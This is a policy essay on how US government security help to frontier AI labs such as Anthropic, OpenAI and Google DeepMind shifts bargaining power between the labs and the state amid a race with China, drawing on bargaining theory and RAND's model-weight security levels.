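# Government security assistance to AI labs and the balance of power between companies and the state in a US-China race to superintelligence

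## What AI companies need to protect, and who in Washington can help

A few private companies, known as frontier labs, build the world's most capable AI systems. The leading American ones are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Many of their leaders expect models to keep improving at a predictable rate as data and computing power grow. Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, that if this holds, superintelligence could arrive within three to five years. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Other researchers are more skeptical. Either way, the United States and China are well ahead of everyone else, and each government watches the other's companies closely.

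That makes the American labs obvious targets for spies. In December 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence and code-breaking agency, said that foreign intelligence services "are actively targeting" the labs' "models, research, and people" and that it was working with the labs to defend them (Lotz, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*, 2026). Security assistance means anything a government does to help a company resist theft, spying or sabotage. It can range from a warning e-mail to officials working in the company's offices.

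In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection from the research organization RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) use no single definition of the US-China "race", and they disagree about whether speed is the danger. Kreps worries most about a long period in which neither side knows what the other has. Brundage thinks fierce competition already pushes companies to cut corners on safety and security. If Brundage is right, the race makes a lab's secrets more valuable and also gives the lab less reason to slow down and guard them, which is a good part of the case for the state to intervene.

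### What a rival state would want

An AI company's most concentrated asset is its model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up a model. They take enormous data centers and a great deal of money to produce, but a thief can copy them with a file transfer. With enough chips, the thief can then run the model, retrain it for other purposes and remove its safeguards. The thief avoids the entire cost of producing that model but doesn't learn how to make the next one, so the benefit shrinks as the victim develops better models.

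Algorithmic secrets keep their value longer. They are unpublished knowledge about how to train a model, such as which mixtures of data work, which experiments failed, and which adjustment keeps a large training run from collapsing. They fit in a short document or in someone's head, and they let a rival get more out of the chips it already owns. According to Segal, the United States had about 75 percent of the total performance of the world's AI chip clusters in May 2025 and China had 15 percent, a ratio of five to one. If American labs also knew a method that got twice as much out of every chip, their effective lead would be ten to one. China could cut that lead back to five to one by stealing the method, without buying any more chips.

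Chips and data centers are harder to steal. A rival can add to its own computing power by smuggling chips past export controls, but sabotaging a data center only slows the lab down. Staff are an easier target, since they know the secrets and hold the passwords. A foreign intelligence service can recruit or blackmail an engineer, and a competitor can hire one, often legally.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, so that some of its abilities carry over without a break-in or access to the weights. A developer opens accounts with an American AI service, sends it a very large number of questions, and trains its own model on the answers. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) says a rival can pick up skills such as reasoning, coding and working as an agent this way without paying the full cost of developing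 them. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) paraphrases a slightly more cautious claim made in April by Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, that the resulting models "appear" to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. A lab can't simply close off this route, because answering customers' questions is its product.

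### How far behind China is

The best Chinese models seem to trail the best American ones by three to eight months, depending on who is measuring. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that every frontier model from 2023 to about the end of 2025 came from the United States, with Chinese models an average of seven months behind and never less than four. In the spring, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind (CAISI 2026).

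The newest estimate is much smaller. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted how many days open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, took to match scores that proprietary models had reached. On December 3, the figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days. The model looked even closer on one composite index at its October launch, scoring 55 against 58 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 53 for both OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026).

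Three months is a fair current estimate of the American lead in released models on general tests, but it probably understates the lead in the areas that worry security officials. When the British and American testing institutes evaluated the earlier Kimi K3 on hacking tasks in July, it performed "significantly below" the newest frontier models (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The labs also have unreleased models that no public ranking covers. The gap could widen again. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives a figure of up to nine months, with export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the pressures.

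Any single number for the gap is also misleading because some of China's progress comes from American work. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) split Chinese capability into a homegrown part (domestic chips, talent and data) and a US-derived part (smuggled chips, distillation, espionage, returning researchers). They think it is more useful to ask how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. They single out distillation because it may account for a lot and looks comparatively fixable. If they are right, the length of the American lead depends partly on how well a few private companies guard their systems, so a government that wants time to be careful has its own reasons to care about their security.

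### Who in Washington can help

A lab can encrypt its disks and hire good guards, but it can't read a foreign spy service's messages or arrest anyone. Only the top level of RAND's five-level scale for lab security, SL5, means protection against the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. A company aiming for SL5 will want help that only a government can give, and several agencies can each provide some of it.

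| Body | What it can offer a lab | What it can withhold or impose |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | Intelligence about foreign hackers, classified testing, expertise in encryption | Test results and threat intelligence |
| FBI (Federal Bureau of Investigation) | Warnings about spies and insiders; investigations and arrests | Its attention; it can also investigate the lab |
| CISA (Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency) | Public advisories, technical help against intrusions | Its help; it has little power to give a lab orders |
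| CAISI | Voluntary testing, comparisons with Chinese models | Its testers' time, and public credit for a good result |
| Commerce Department | Export controls that keep advanced chips from Chinese rivals | Permission for the lab's own exports |
| Pentagon | Contracts, access to classified work | Contracts; it can label a company a supply chain risk |
| Director of National Intelligence | Coordination and intelligence from across the spy agencies | A place for the lab's problems on those agencies' agenda |

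The NSA is currently the most important agency. It is part of the Pentagon, and the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, oversees it along with the other intelligence agencies. Clayton also leads President Trump's task force on superintelligence. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, calls the NSA the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test top models for dangerous abilities. That is probably too strong, since CAISI helped run the hacking tests on Kimi K3, but it is consistent with the administration's shift of authority toward the NSA.

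An executive order of June 2, 2026 told the NSA, CISA and the Treasury to build a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations. The same agencies decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A letter to the White House from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) notes that the order also lets the NSA's director decide when to share the assessments with the developers. A lab could therefore submit a model and never receive the results.

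Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote because of press reports that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its test results. In July, CAISI (2026) still published an assessment of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and found that it lagged behind the US frontier. But GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 are both Chinese models, so neither assessment shows whether CAISI may still publish results on American ones. The type of tester matters to the labs because an open, civilian agency gives them findings they can use and show to customers, while an intelligence agency can keep its findings to itself.

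### From advice to ownership

Integration is the degree to which government staff, rules, money or ownership become part of running a lab. Its forms can be arranged like rungs on a ladder, with each higher rung usually giving the state a larger role in the lab.

1. Advice and threat briefings. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA published a joint warning that named six Chinese companies, among them DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. The agencies accused them of using distillation to extract billions of tokens (short chunks of text) from American models since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). A lab can read such a warning and do nothing. It may not get much protection from this rung either: Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that the plan Washington announced in the spring would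 worry China's labs.

2. Testing of models. The NSA has a key role in the government's voluntary testing program, and one of its top officials said in August that it wants access to "all" AI models, as DiMolfetta reported in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026). The lab gets expert scrutiny, and officials find out what it has built, possibly before the public does.

3. Vetting of staff. The NSA is weighing a rule that people in the AI industry must hold government security clearances to do sensitive work on cryptography, two unnamed sources told Reuters in December 2026, in a story that ran as The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. Reuters could not find out how the agency would enforce it. Clearances keep some spies out. They also give whoever grants them a say in which employees may work on what.

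4. Government personnel on site. The clearest American example comes from another industry. Since the late 1970s the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed its own inspectors at nuclear power plants, where they watch daily operations and don't have to rely on the owner's reports.

5. Power over releases. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several AI models, and compares the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. The NSA disputes part of this picture. In the statement that Lotz quotes, it denied that it was slowing down advances in technology.

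6. Ownership. In August 2025 the US government took a stake of roughly 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel.

The order of the rungs is only rough. The government's Intel stake came without a board seat, so an official who can block a release may have more influence over a company than a government that owns a tenth of it. Control without ownership, through contracts, rules and other means, is called soft nationalization. A lab can also be on several rungs at once, and the help it wants on one may come with demands from another.

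### Who needs whom

Bargaining power is a party's ability to get terms close to those it wants. It depends largely on the party's outside option, meaning what it gets if negotiations fail. For example, an employee with a second job offer can push harder for a raise than one with no savings and no other offer, because the first can leave if the employer refuses.

A frontier lab that refuses the government's terms can keep operating with its own defenses and paying customers, but at a higher risk of theft. How much the refusal hurts it depends on how capable the spies are and whether officials would punish it. The government can turn to another lab, but it has few to choose from. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) counts three frontier champions in the United States and dozens of strong companies in China. It would be expensive for the government to build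 its own lab. Segal notes that Washington put about $3.3 billion into nondefense AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, while American private investment in AI passed $109 billion in 2024. The first figure leaves out military spending, so the true ratio is less lopsided, but the expertise is still in the companies.

The government's remaining option is coercion. Early in 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons. Segal takes the episode as proof that AI firms and the state have not yet reached a stable balance. It also illustrates their mutual dependence, since the US military was still using Anthropic's Claude model in operations against Iran at the time.

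Security assistance can change how well a company and the government would each fare without an agreement, so it is hard to say in advance which will gain leverage. In the RAND collection, Vaynman and Volpe count state-provided resources among the benefits that could draw companies into a regime of common standards, so on their account a government can trade help for compliance. A lab that has built its defenses around NSA intelligence and cleared staff would also lose a lot if the agency withdrew. But a lab that spies can no longer steal from has less to fear from a breakdown in talks, and a state that has spent years securing one company will find it hard to start again with another. Delaying an agreement hurts both sides because China is making progress.

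## What bargaining theory predicts when a state protects a company

Economists can quantify how much a better outside option improves a side's deal. Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) lists a few conditions that a reasonable agreement between two people should meet, such as wasting nothing and treating people in equal positions equally. The only division that meets all the conditions is the one that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over their outside options.

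The result is simple if value can pass freely between the two sides, as money can. Call the joint value of a deal *V*, the lab's outside option *L* and the state's outside option *S*. Cooperation adds *V* − *L* − *S*, and each side gets its outside option plus half of that:

- lab's payoff = *L* + (*V* − *L* − *S*) / 2
- state's payoff = *S* + (*V* − *L* − *S*) / 2

"Value" has to cover everything the two sides care about, including revenue, secrecy, access to models and the final say over releases, and putting all of that on one scale is a big simplification. The equal split is also an assumption, although Rasmusen, an economist at Indiana University, supports it with the intuition that the side with the bigger share loses more if talks break down, and so has less reason to be tough.

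### A worked example

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a lab and the government can produce 100 together, while without a deal the lab would get 40 and the government 20. Cooperation adds 40, and if they split that gain equally, the lab ends up with 60 and the government with 40. Then foreign spies get better at breaking into the lab, and what it would get without a deal drops to 20. The deal is still worth 100, but the gain to split is now 60, so each side gets 50, and the lab has lost 10 before the government has offered help or asked for anything.

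When the government then helps, better security raises the joint value to 120, but the lab's outside option falls to 10 because it now relies on the government's people and intelligence. The lab gets 55 and the state gets 65. The lab gets 5 more than it did without help, but its share falls from 50 percent to about 46 percent. If the dependence had cut its outside option to 0, the lab would have received 50, the same as without help.

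Help can also strengthen the lab's bargaining position. Starting from the 50 to 50 split, if the state comes to depend on the lab's models and the state's option falls from 20 to 0, the lab gets 60. If the government instead teaches the lab to defend itself, and the know-how the lab keeps raises its own option from 20 to 50, the lab gets 65.

| Situation | Joint value | Lab's option | State's option | Lab gets | State gets |
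|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No serious threat of theft | 100 | 40 | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| Spies threaten the lab | 100 | 20 | 20 | 50 | 50 |
| Help that the lab depends on | 120 | 10 | 20 | 55 | 65 |
| State depends on the lab's models | 100 | 20 | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| Help that leaves know-how behind | 100 | 50 | 20 | 65 | 35 |

Government help can shift bargaining power toward the state or toward the lab. A daily feed of intelligence about foreign hackers makes the lab dependent on the state, because last month's feed is of little use. A course that teaches the lab's engineers to divide their network into separate parts gives them knowledge that nobody can take back. Much real assistance has both effects. When government hackers test a lab's defenses, they give it a list of holes to fix, but the list goes out of date as the lab changes its systems.

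A lab that cares about its independence should ask for training and designs, and officials who want influence should offer services. The leading labs don't seem to have focused on asking for training and designs. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), both Anthropic and OpenAI proposed that federal agencies give companies "classified threat intelligence", a kind of help that needs constant renewal.

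The state also depends on the company. The NSA was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos model by June 2026 to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. Washington can turn to another American lab, but most governments have no frontier lab of their own. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) warns that they may have to accept conditions, such as limits on technology cooperation with China, to keep access to the best models. A government can improve its position by keeping an open-weight model in reserve, since no supplier can switch it off. This is an uncomfortable fallback for Washington because the best open-weight models are Chinese.

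A weak outside option may not improve a deal at all, which is a serious objection to using outside options in this way. An employee gains little by mentioning a job offer that pays less than the current salary, because the boss knows the employee won't take it. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, argue that an outside option has no effect on the final deal unless someone would really leave to take it, and their experiment supported this over the conventional method. If they are right, and neither side earns anything while talks continue, every deal worth 100 in the table is split 50-50. Even the know-how gains the lab nothing extra until the lab's outside option rises above 50.

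*The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) offers a way to choose which payoffs to use in the formula. If both sides want to settle because they lose by waiting, the formula should use what each gets while the dispute continues. If they want to settle because talks might collapse, it should use what each gets after a collapse. The first case usually fits an American lab and the American government better, because they can't really leave each other. The table still works in that case, and the lab's "option" is how well it could protect itself and serve customers during a long dispute.

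### Hold-up

The formula also leaves out the order of events. A lab has to spend money and reorganize before it gets much protection, and the government can change the terms afterwards.

In his Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart (2017) explains the problem using the example of a power plant that locates next to a coal mine. The two companies sign a long contract covering the quantity, quality and price of coal. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the impurity that matters, and the contract doesn't mention it. The mine can legally send high-ash coal, which is cheaper to dig but more expensive to burn. It can also demand a high price for anything better, because the plant would have to pay a lot to transport coal from elsewhere. Economists call it hold-up when one side demands better terms after the other has made an investment it can't take elsewhere.

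Oliver Williamson and others described such situations informally in the 1970s. Grossman and Hart, and later Hart and Moore, built formal models around the fact that no contract covers everything, so it matters who has the right to decide whatever the contract leaves out. Hart calls this the residual right of control, and the owner of an asset normally has it.

A contract between a lab and a security agency will have large gaps, because nobody can list what a model two generations from now will be able to do. How badly a gap can hurt the lab depends on the type of help the agency gives.

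Security clearances leave a lab more exposed to government pressure than any other form of assistance. The government grants them, renews them and can suspend them without owning any of the company. If a lab moves its most sensitive research to a team of cleared staff, it has to reassign the researchers who can't get a clearance, many of them foreign citizens, and some will leave. If officials later want earlier access to new models, they can pressure the lab just by letting renewals slow down.

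A secure site gives the government less leverage over a lab than some other kinds of help, because its walls, guards and shielded rooms keep working after a dispute, although the site may lose its official approval for classified work. The leverage from embedded government staff depends on what they do. If they run the lab's monitoring, their departure leaves that work understaffed, but if they train the lab's own employees, much of the skill stays.

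The state can also become dependent on a lab. An agency that builds its software around one lab's model is in the same position as the power plant, and the lab can refuse a new use that isn't in the contract or ask a higher price for it.

The theory predicts that parties who expect hold-up may accept a worse arrangement to avoid it. In Hart's example, the plant may locate at an equal distance from several mines, even though all of its coal then costs more to transport. A lab that fears hold-up may likewise buy weaker protection from private firms, or keep its best researchers out of the clearance system. The government's power over the lab then makes the lab less secure, so a state that mainly wants to stop Chinese theft has a reason to limit that power. It could do so by paying for the secure site up front, or by promising long notice before it withdraws any service.

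Sappington and Stiglitz (1987) argue in *Privatization, Information, and Incentives* that a government's promise not to intervene is more credible when production is in private hands, because intervening then takes more effort. Each step toward integrating the company with the state makes intervention easier, and so probably makes the promise less credible.

The power plant could also end the hold-up by buying the mine. Hart points out two problems with this. The mine's manager, now an employee, has less reason to think of improvements, because the new owner can veto them or take most of the gain. And the purchase achieves little if nobody else can run the mine, since the manager can then demand a huge raise. Both problems look worse at a frontier lab, where much of the value lies in what the researchers know. A government that seized the weights and the data centers could still have to bargain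 with a few hundred people who can resign.

On the other hand, Hart, Shleifer and Vishny used the same theory to argue against private maximum-security prisons. A prison company can save money by hiring cheap, unskilled guards, and a contract can't easily rule this out. They favored private companies for garbage collection and the state for prisons, the police and the army. A lab's security resembles the quality of the guards, since it is hard to specify in a contract and tempting to save money on. Its research is the sort of work they would leave to a private owner. I don't think the theory determines which consideration matters more for a company that does both.

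Control can also depend on events. Hart cites Kaplan and Strömberg's study of venture capital contracts, which found that investors often gain control of a start-up's board if its earnings or net worth fall below a set level, and give up most of their control if it does very well. A lab and a government could similarly agree that officials get a say over releases only after a confirmed break-in or above a certain level of capability. This would shrink the gap in the contract, but it would give a good deal of power to whoever measures the capability.

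Maskin and Tirole showed that fully rational parties could write contracts that make ownership unnecessary. Hart knows of no one who has done so and concludes that real people aren't fully rational. The theory's dependence on that conclusion is a reason to trust the direction of these effects more than any estimate of their size.

### Patience and the race with China

In Rubinstein's *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1982), two players take turns proposing how to divide a pie. If each player loses a fixed amount with every round of talks, the one who loses less gets all or nearly all of the pie. The split is less extreme if delay instead reduces the pie's value by a percentage for each player. When offers follow each other quickly, the players' shares are inversely proportional to their rates of loss. For example, if a lab loses 2 percent a month from delay and the state loses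 1 percent, the state gets two thirds of the pie.

Both players can work out who would suffer more from a delay, so they settle at once, on terms that favor the more patient one. Nash's even split therefore assumes that both are equally patient.

*An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model*, which gave the players unequal patience, found that learning and fairness also shaped how real people bargained, and that they tended to refuse unfair offers. *One-sided uncertainty and delay in reputational bargaining*, by Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti, shows that agreement can take a long time when one side has private knowledge of its own patience and can delay its first demand. A lab likewise doesn't know how worried officials are about China, and some officials may have an interest in hiding this.

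A close race with China probably weakens a lab that is in a dispute with the government alone, but strengthens the labs as a group, because the number of labs involved affects which side is more impatient. If officials hold up a single lab, its American rivals can overtake it within weeks, and a Chinese open-weight model may be only three months behind. The government cares more about the country's lead than about which company holds it, so it can wait. If officials slow down every American lab at once, no lab loses ground to a domestic rival, but the national lead shrinks. The government then has more reason to hurry, though the labs would still lose some customers to Chinese companies.

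The risk of theft gives the state another reason to be impatient. If officials think Chinese spies could copy the lab's model weights this month, they can't spend six months arguing over who will sit in its offices.

Rivalry also changes how damaging a month of delay is. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple model of this. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's project succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise ends in disaster. A number called enmity measures how much each team minds losing, from 0 (the team doesn't care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

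If all the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the runner-up divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1 (complete safety). With enmity at 1, a leader that is 0.8 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.8, and a leader that is 0.2 ahead chooses 0.2. Halving enmity would double the second leader's safety level to 0.4.

Security conditions can slow a lab down just as safety precautions do. Background checks, waiting for a classified test and moving research to a locked site all take time. If Chinese labs halve the gap, the model implies that the leading American lab will accept about half as much delay. The lab may offer concessions to avoid the delay, such as early access for officials or a government observer at its meetings, so the state can gain influence just by being able to cause delays.

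Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates the size of the effect by modeling the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing labs get through this period in 18 months, while a common rule on how much computing power goes to research would stretch it to 69 months. The racing labs accept an extra month only if it reduces cumulative hazard, the monthly risk of catastrophe added up over the period, by at least 0.083. Of that, 0.0075 comes from the ordinary loss from waiting and the fact that each lab bears only part of the risk it creates, and the rest comes from the contest for commercial leadership.

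Gan took the 18 months from a scenario and chose the strength of the contest to fit the racing speed, so this result isn't a measurement. The direction of the effects is more robust. More labs make each one race harder in most versions of the model, and one lab's restraint achieves much less than a rule for all of them. Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed, so in the model it doesn't slow the race.

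Another of Gan's results complicates the case for security assistance. If every lab published its findings at once, no lab could get ahead, and all of them would slow to the pace of the common rule. Guarding secrets lets a lab get ahead, which preserves the incentive to race. But publication would also give China the findings, as Gan notes, so a government that wants both secrecy and a slower race probably has to limit speed directly.

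The two governments are racing as well. Tan's *The Suicide Region* notes that standard investment theory implies both countries should wait when the technology is so uncertain, yet both are speeding up. It explains this as a preemption game, in which each side moves early because it fears the other will move first. If so, Washington isn't a patient bargainer either, and it may give up a lot to a lab that promises to reach superintelligence first.

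### Several labs, several agencies and officials on the inside

If there are several labs instead of one, the state can use one lab's offer to get better terms from another. If a second lab offered the state a deal worth 40 in the earlier 50 to 50 case, the state's outside option would rise from 20 to 40, and the first lab's payoff would fall from 50 to 40. Labs may also compete to get government protection first, since it could win them classified contracts and cautious customers.

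This works only if the state can do without any particular lab. Frontier labs probably know many of the same algorithmic secrets, so a Chinese spy who can't get into the best-defended lab will try the worst-defended one. A government that wants to keep the secrets in the country has to protect every lab, so it can't credibly threaten to abandon a careless one. The careless lab may even get better terms than a lab that has already paid for its own good security.

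The Pentagon, the Commerce Department and the NSA each control something a lab needs, so each can ask for its own concession. Schmidt (1995), in *Incomplete Contracts and Privatization*, describes a similar problem in a model by Laffont and Tirole, where a manager answers to both a regulator and a private owner, who set incentives without coordinating. The manager works less hard, and production ends up further from the efficient level, than if the manager answered to only one of them. A lab that must satisfy investors and three agencies could be worse off still.

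Disagreement between agencies can also help a lab. If the NSA's terms are too intrusive, the lab may get a milder version of the same testing from CAISI, which gives it an outside option. It loses that option if one agency takes over all the testing. But the lab can't rely on one agency's promise if another agency can override it. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) concludes from the dispute over Anthropic's Fable 5 model that it was unclear who in Washington had the authority to restrict a release.

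Officials working inside a lab can also learn things that weaken its bargaining position. Nash's formula assumes that both sides know each other's options, but in practice a lab can bluff. In the example, a lab whose real outside option is 20 gets 50. If it convinces officials that the option is 40, it gets 60. The lab loses that extra 10 if an embedded team can see how weak its defenses are. If the team also learns how the lab trains its models, the state may become less dependent on the lab.

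Schmidt assumes that control of a company brings inside information about it. After Britain privatized British Telecom, the government presumably found it harder to get detailed information about the firm. A government that knows less has to leave the owner some extra profit to get honest answers. In Schmidt's model, this profit usefully rewards the manager for cutting costs. If the government were fully informed, it would take the savings, and a manager who expected this would make no extra effort. Similarly, a lab's researchers would have less reason to look for a new training method or a cheaper defense if officials could see it and pass it on to the lab's competitors.

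Information also affects the race between labs, but two of the models disagree on how. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, knowing about the other teams raises the risk of disaster. With two teams, enmity at 1 and capabilities between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent if no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and 67 percent if every team knows all of them. But *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that secrecy makes restraint harder. It models two firms that can speed up or pause at any time while safety research advances steadily. A firm that can hide its progress for a while can build a bigger lead before the other reacts, so it has more reason to break a mutual slowdown.

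The models differ because the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose their safety level once and can't respond to each other later, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms watch each other and adjust. Fudenberg and Koh's setting seems closer to a world in which officials sit inside several labs for years, and it suggests that these officials could support a slowdown by confirming that nobody is cheating. To do that, they would have to tell each lab something about the others, which intelligence agencies don't usually like to do. Fudenberg and Koh also find that patient firms are more likely to hold back, so if a close race makes everyone impatient, a slowdown would depend more on inspection.

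### What the models leave out

The biggest omission is coercion. In the table, a state that depends on a lab's models gets less. A real government might instead try to force the lab to cooperate, and the Cairo Review predicts that the state will demand guaranteed access and override rights once frontier models become central to military operations. Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) later extended the theory to cover threats. A threat helps the side that makes it if carrying it out would hurt the other side more. Suppose the two sides start with 50 each, and the state can credibly threaten a measure that would cut the lab's outside option from 20 to 0 and the state's own from 20 to 10. The state then gets 55 without having to carry out the threat.

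The credibility of a threat depends on its legal basis. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private industry, to make Anthropic change its terms of service. jhallard notes in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that it is still unclear how the act could have applied. A threat with a weak legal basis is weaker because the lab can go to court, though the lab would lose time even in a case it eventually won. Courts can also stop officials from keeping promises they had no legal authority to make.

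Public opinion can change both sides' options during a dispute. A president may hesitate to cripple a product that millions of voters use, and a lab that has turned down government help will get little sympathy if China then steals its weights. Companies know this and try to shape the debate, including by citing the race with China, which can be both a real concern and a useful argument for them. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* describes how OpenAI told the federal government that regulation by individual states could undermine national security.

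Finally, both the lab and the state are made up of people with their own interests. An official may want a bigger budget or a later job at the lab. Schmidt discusses a model by Shapiro and Willig in which keeping a regulator less informed is useful because it makes a private agenda harder to pursue. The same worry underlies the argument that centralizing AI development would concentrate power in too few hands. Executives have private interests too, and Hart counts the satisfaction of pursuing a vision for the company among the benefits that investors cannot share. A chief executive offered 55 instead of 50 might refuse because someone else would then decide when to release a model.

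## Security studies and the record of Chinese attempts to copy American models

How much government help a lab needs depends on which attackers it can stop on its own. The usual reference for judging this is RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which examines what it would take to protect a frontier model's weights from attackers of varying skill.

The study drew on interviews with 32 experts, or 31 by the count in its conclusion. Fourteen held senior jobs at frontier labs, and four more had worked at one. The rest were six government national security staff, six people from the wider security industry and two specialists in insider threats.

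The researchers listed 38 "attack vectors", meaning distinct methods that could bring someone closer to the weights. A method went on the list if they found a real attack that had used it, if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that weren't public. The list has nine groups:

- running unauthorized code
- abusing stolen passwords and other credentials
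- breaking the system that controls access
- getting around that system altogether
- attacks specific to AI, including distillation
- eavesdropping and other unusual access to data or networks
- physical entry
- compromising suppliers
- human intelligence, such as bribery and extortion

Strength against one group doesn't make up for weakness against another, because a lab with flawless software can still lose its weights to a bribed technician.

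The experts scored from 1 to 5 how feasible each method would be for each of five classes of attacker, assuming the target was an average technology company with ordinary security. A high score meant that a single operation would probably make progress toward the weights, which is easier than stealing them. The researchers then showed the experts tentative scores, collected objections and held workshops. The final scores only roughly represent the middle of the experts' opinions, since some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers.

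| Attacker | Rough size of one operation | Budget, up to | Level meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | One person for several days | $1,000 | SL1 |
| Professionals looking for easy targets | One person for several weeks | $10,000 | SL2 |
| Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten people for several months | $1 million | SL3 |
| Leading states, standard operations | 100 people for a year | $10 million | SL4 |
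| Leading states, top priorities | 1,000 people for years | $1 billion | SL5 |

Insiders have much less money and skill than a crime syndicate, but they are in the same category because they already have access and cost about as much to defend against. The most capable states can run more than 100 standard operations a year, but only a handful of top-level ones.

Each security level is a set of measures that should defeat the attackers in its row. At SL3, few people can access the weights, and only through software that makes copying hard. There are two independent layers of defense, so one still works if the other fails. SL4 has four layers, as well as hardware that limits how fast data can leave, integrity tests for some employees and vetting of investors. SL5 has eight layers and protection equivalent to what the government requires for its most closely held secrets. Except when the model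 is serving customers, its weights are kept on a network with no outside connection.

RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and that implementing all of its measures would probably require help from the national security community. But the study covers what companies can do, so it doesn't specify what help each agency should provide.

The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed most about SL4 and SL5, the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Secrecy may be one reason for the disagreement. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of such attacks they knew of had never become public. The people with the best evidence in favor of government help therefore can't show most of it to the companies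 that would have to accept its terms.

### What a lab can't supply alone

A lab can hire people who have fought foreign hackers. Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director of the NSA, has already advised on the industry's draft security standard. But former officials don't bring their agency's current intercepts with them. In *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, Feith told the House Intelligence Committee that labs face states whose capabilities and intelligence no private company can match. He wants permanent channels for classified warnings, help during break-ins, and government support with vetting and investigations.

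Labs are similarly limited in counterintelligence, the work of finding and stopping foreign spies. A lab can notice that an employee is downloading strange files, but it has no agents who could find out that a foreign service is paying the employee.

Vetting is harder to classify, because private companies can do some of it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes five tiers of staff. Everyone fills in a private version of the SF-86, the long questionnaire that the government uses for security clearances, and the lab checks the answers against sources that a company may lawfully use. For the top two tiers, it also interviews the employee and their references. It repeats the screening every 13 to 18 months. The standard calls this the strongest feasible private substitute for government clearances, but it also calls private vetting "inherently limited"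 and leaves open whether it is good enough for SL5. If it isn't, the standard suggests classified contracts, information sharing or a new law.

Government vetting creates sensitive records that can themselves be stolen. Chinese state hackers once stole 22 million records from the US government's personnel office, including details that people had given to get clearances. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (Ladish, 2024) uses the case to show how hard it is, even for a government, to stop a motivated state. The clearance form asks about debts, relationships and foreign contacts, which a blackmailer could use. If thousands of AI researchers fill it in, their answers become another target for hackers.

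Labs depend mostly on chip companies for specially built hardware. SL5 calls for AI chips that protect the weights even if an attacker controls the host computer or gets hold of the chip. Thiergart and colleagues point out that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the main processor for part of this protection, and that commercial chips aren't designed to resist physical attacks. Chip designers have to include such features before a design is final, so labs must request them years ahead. Washington could help by funding research. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* lists proposals for partnerships with agencies such as DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, among the expected results of the project behind the standard.

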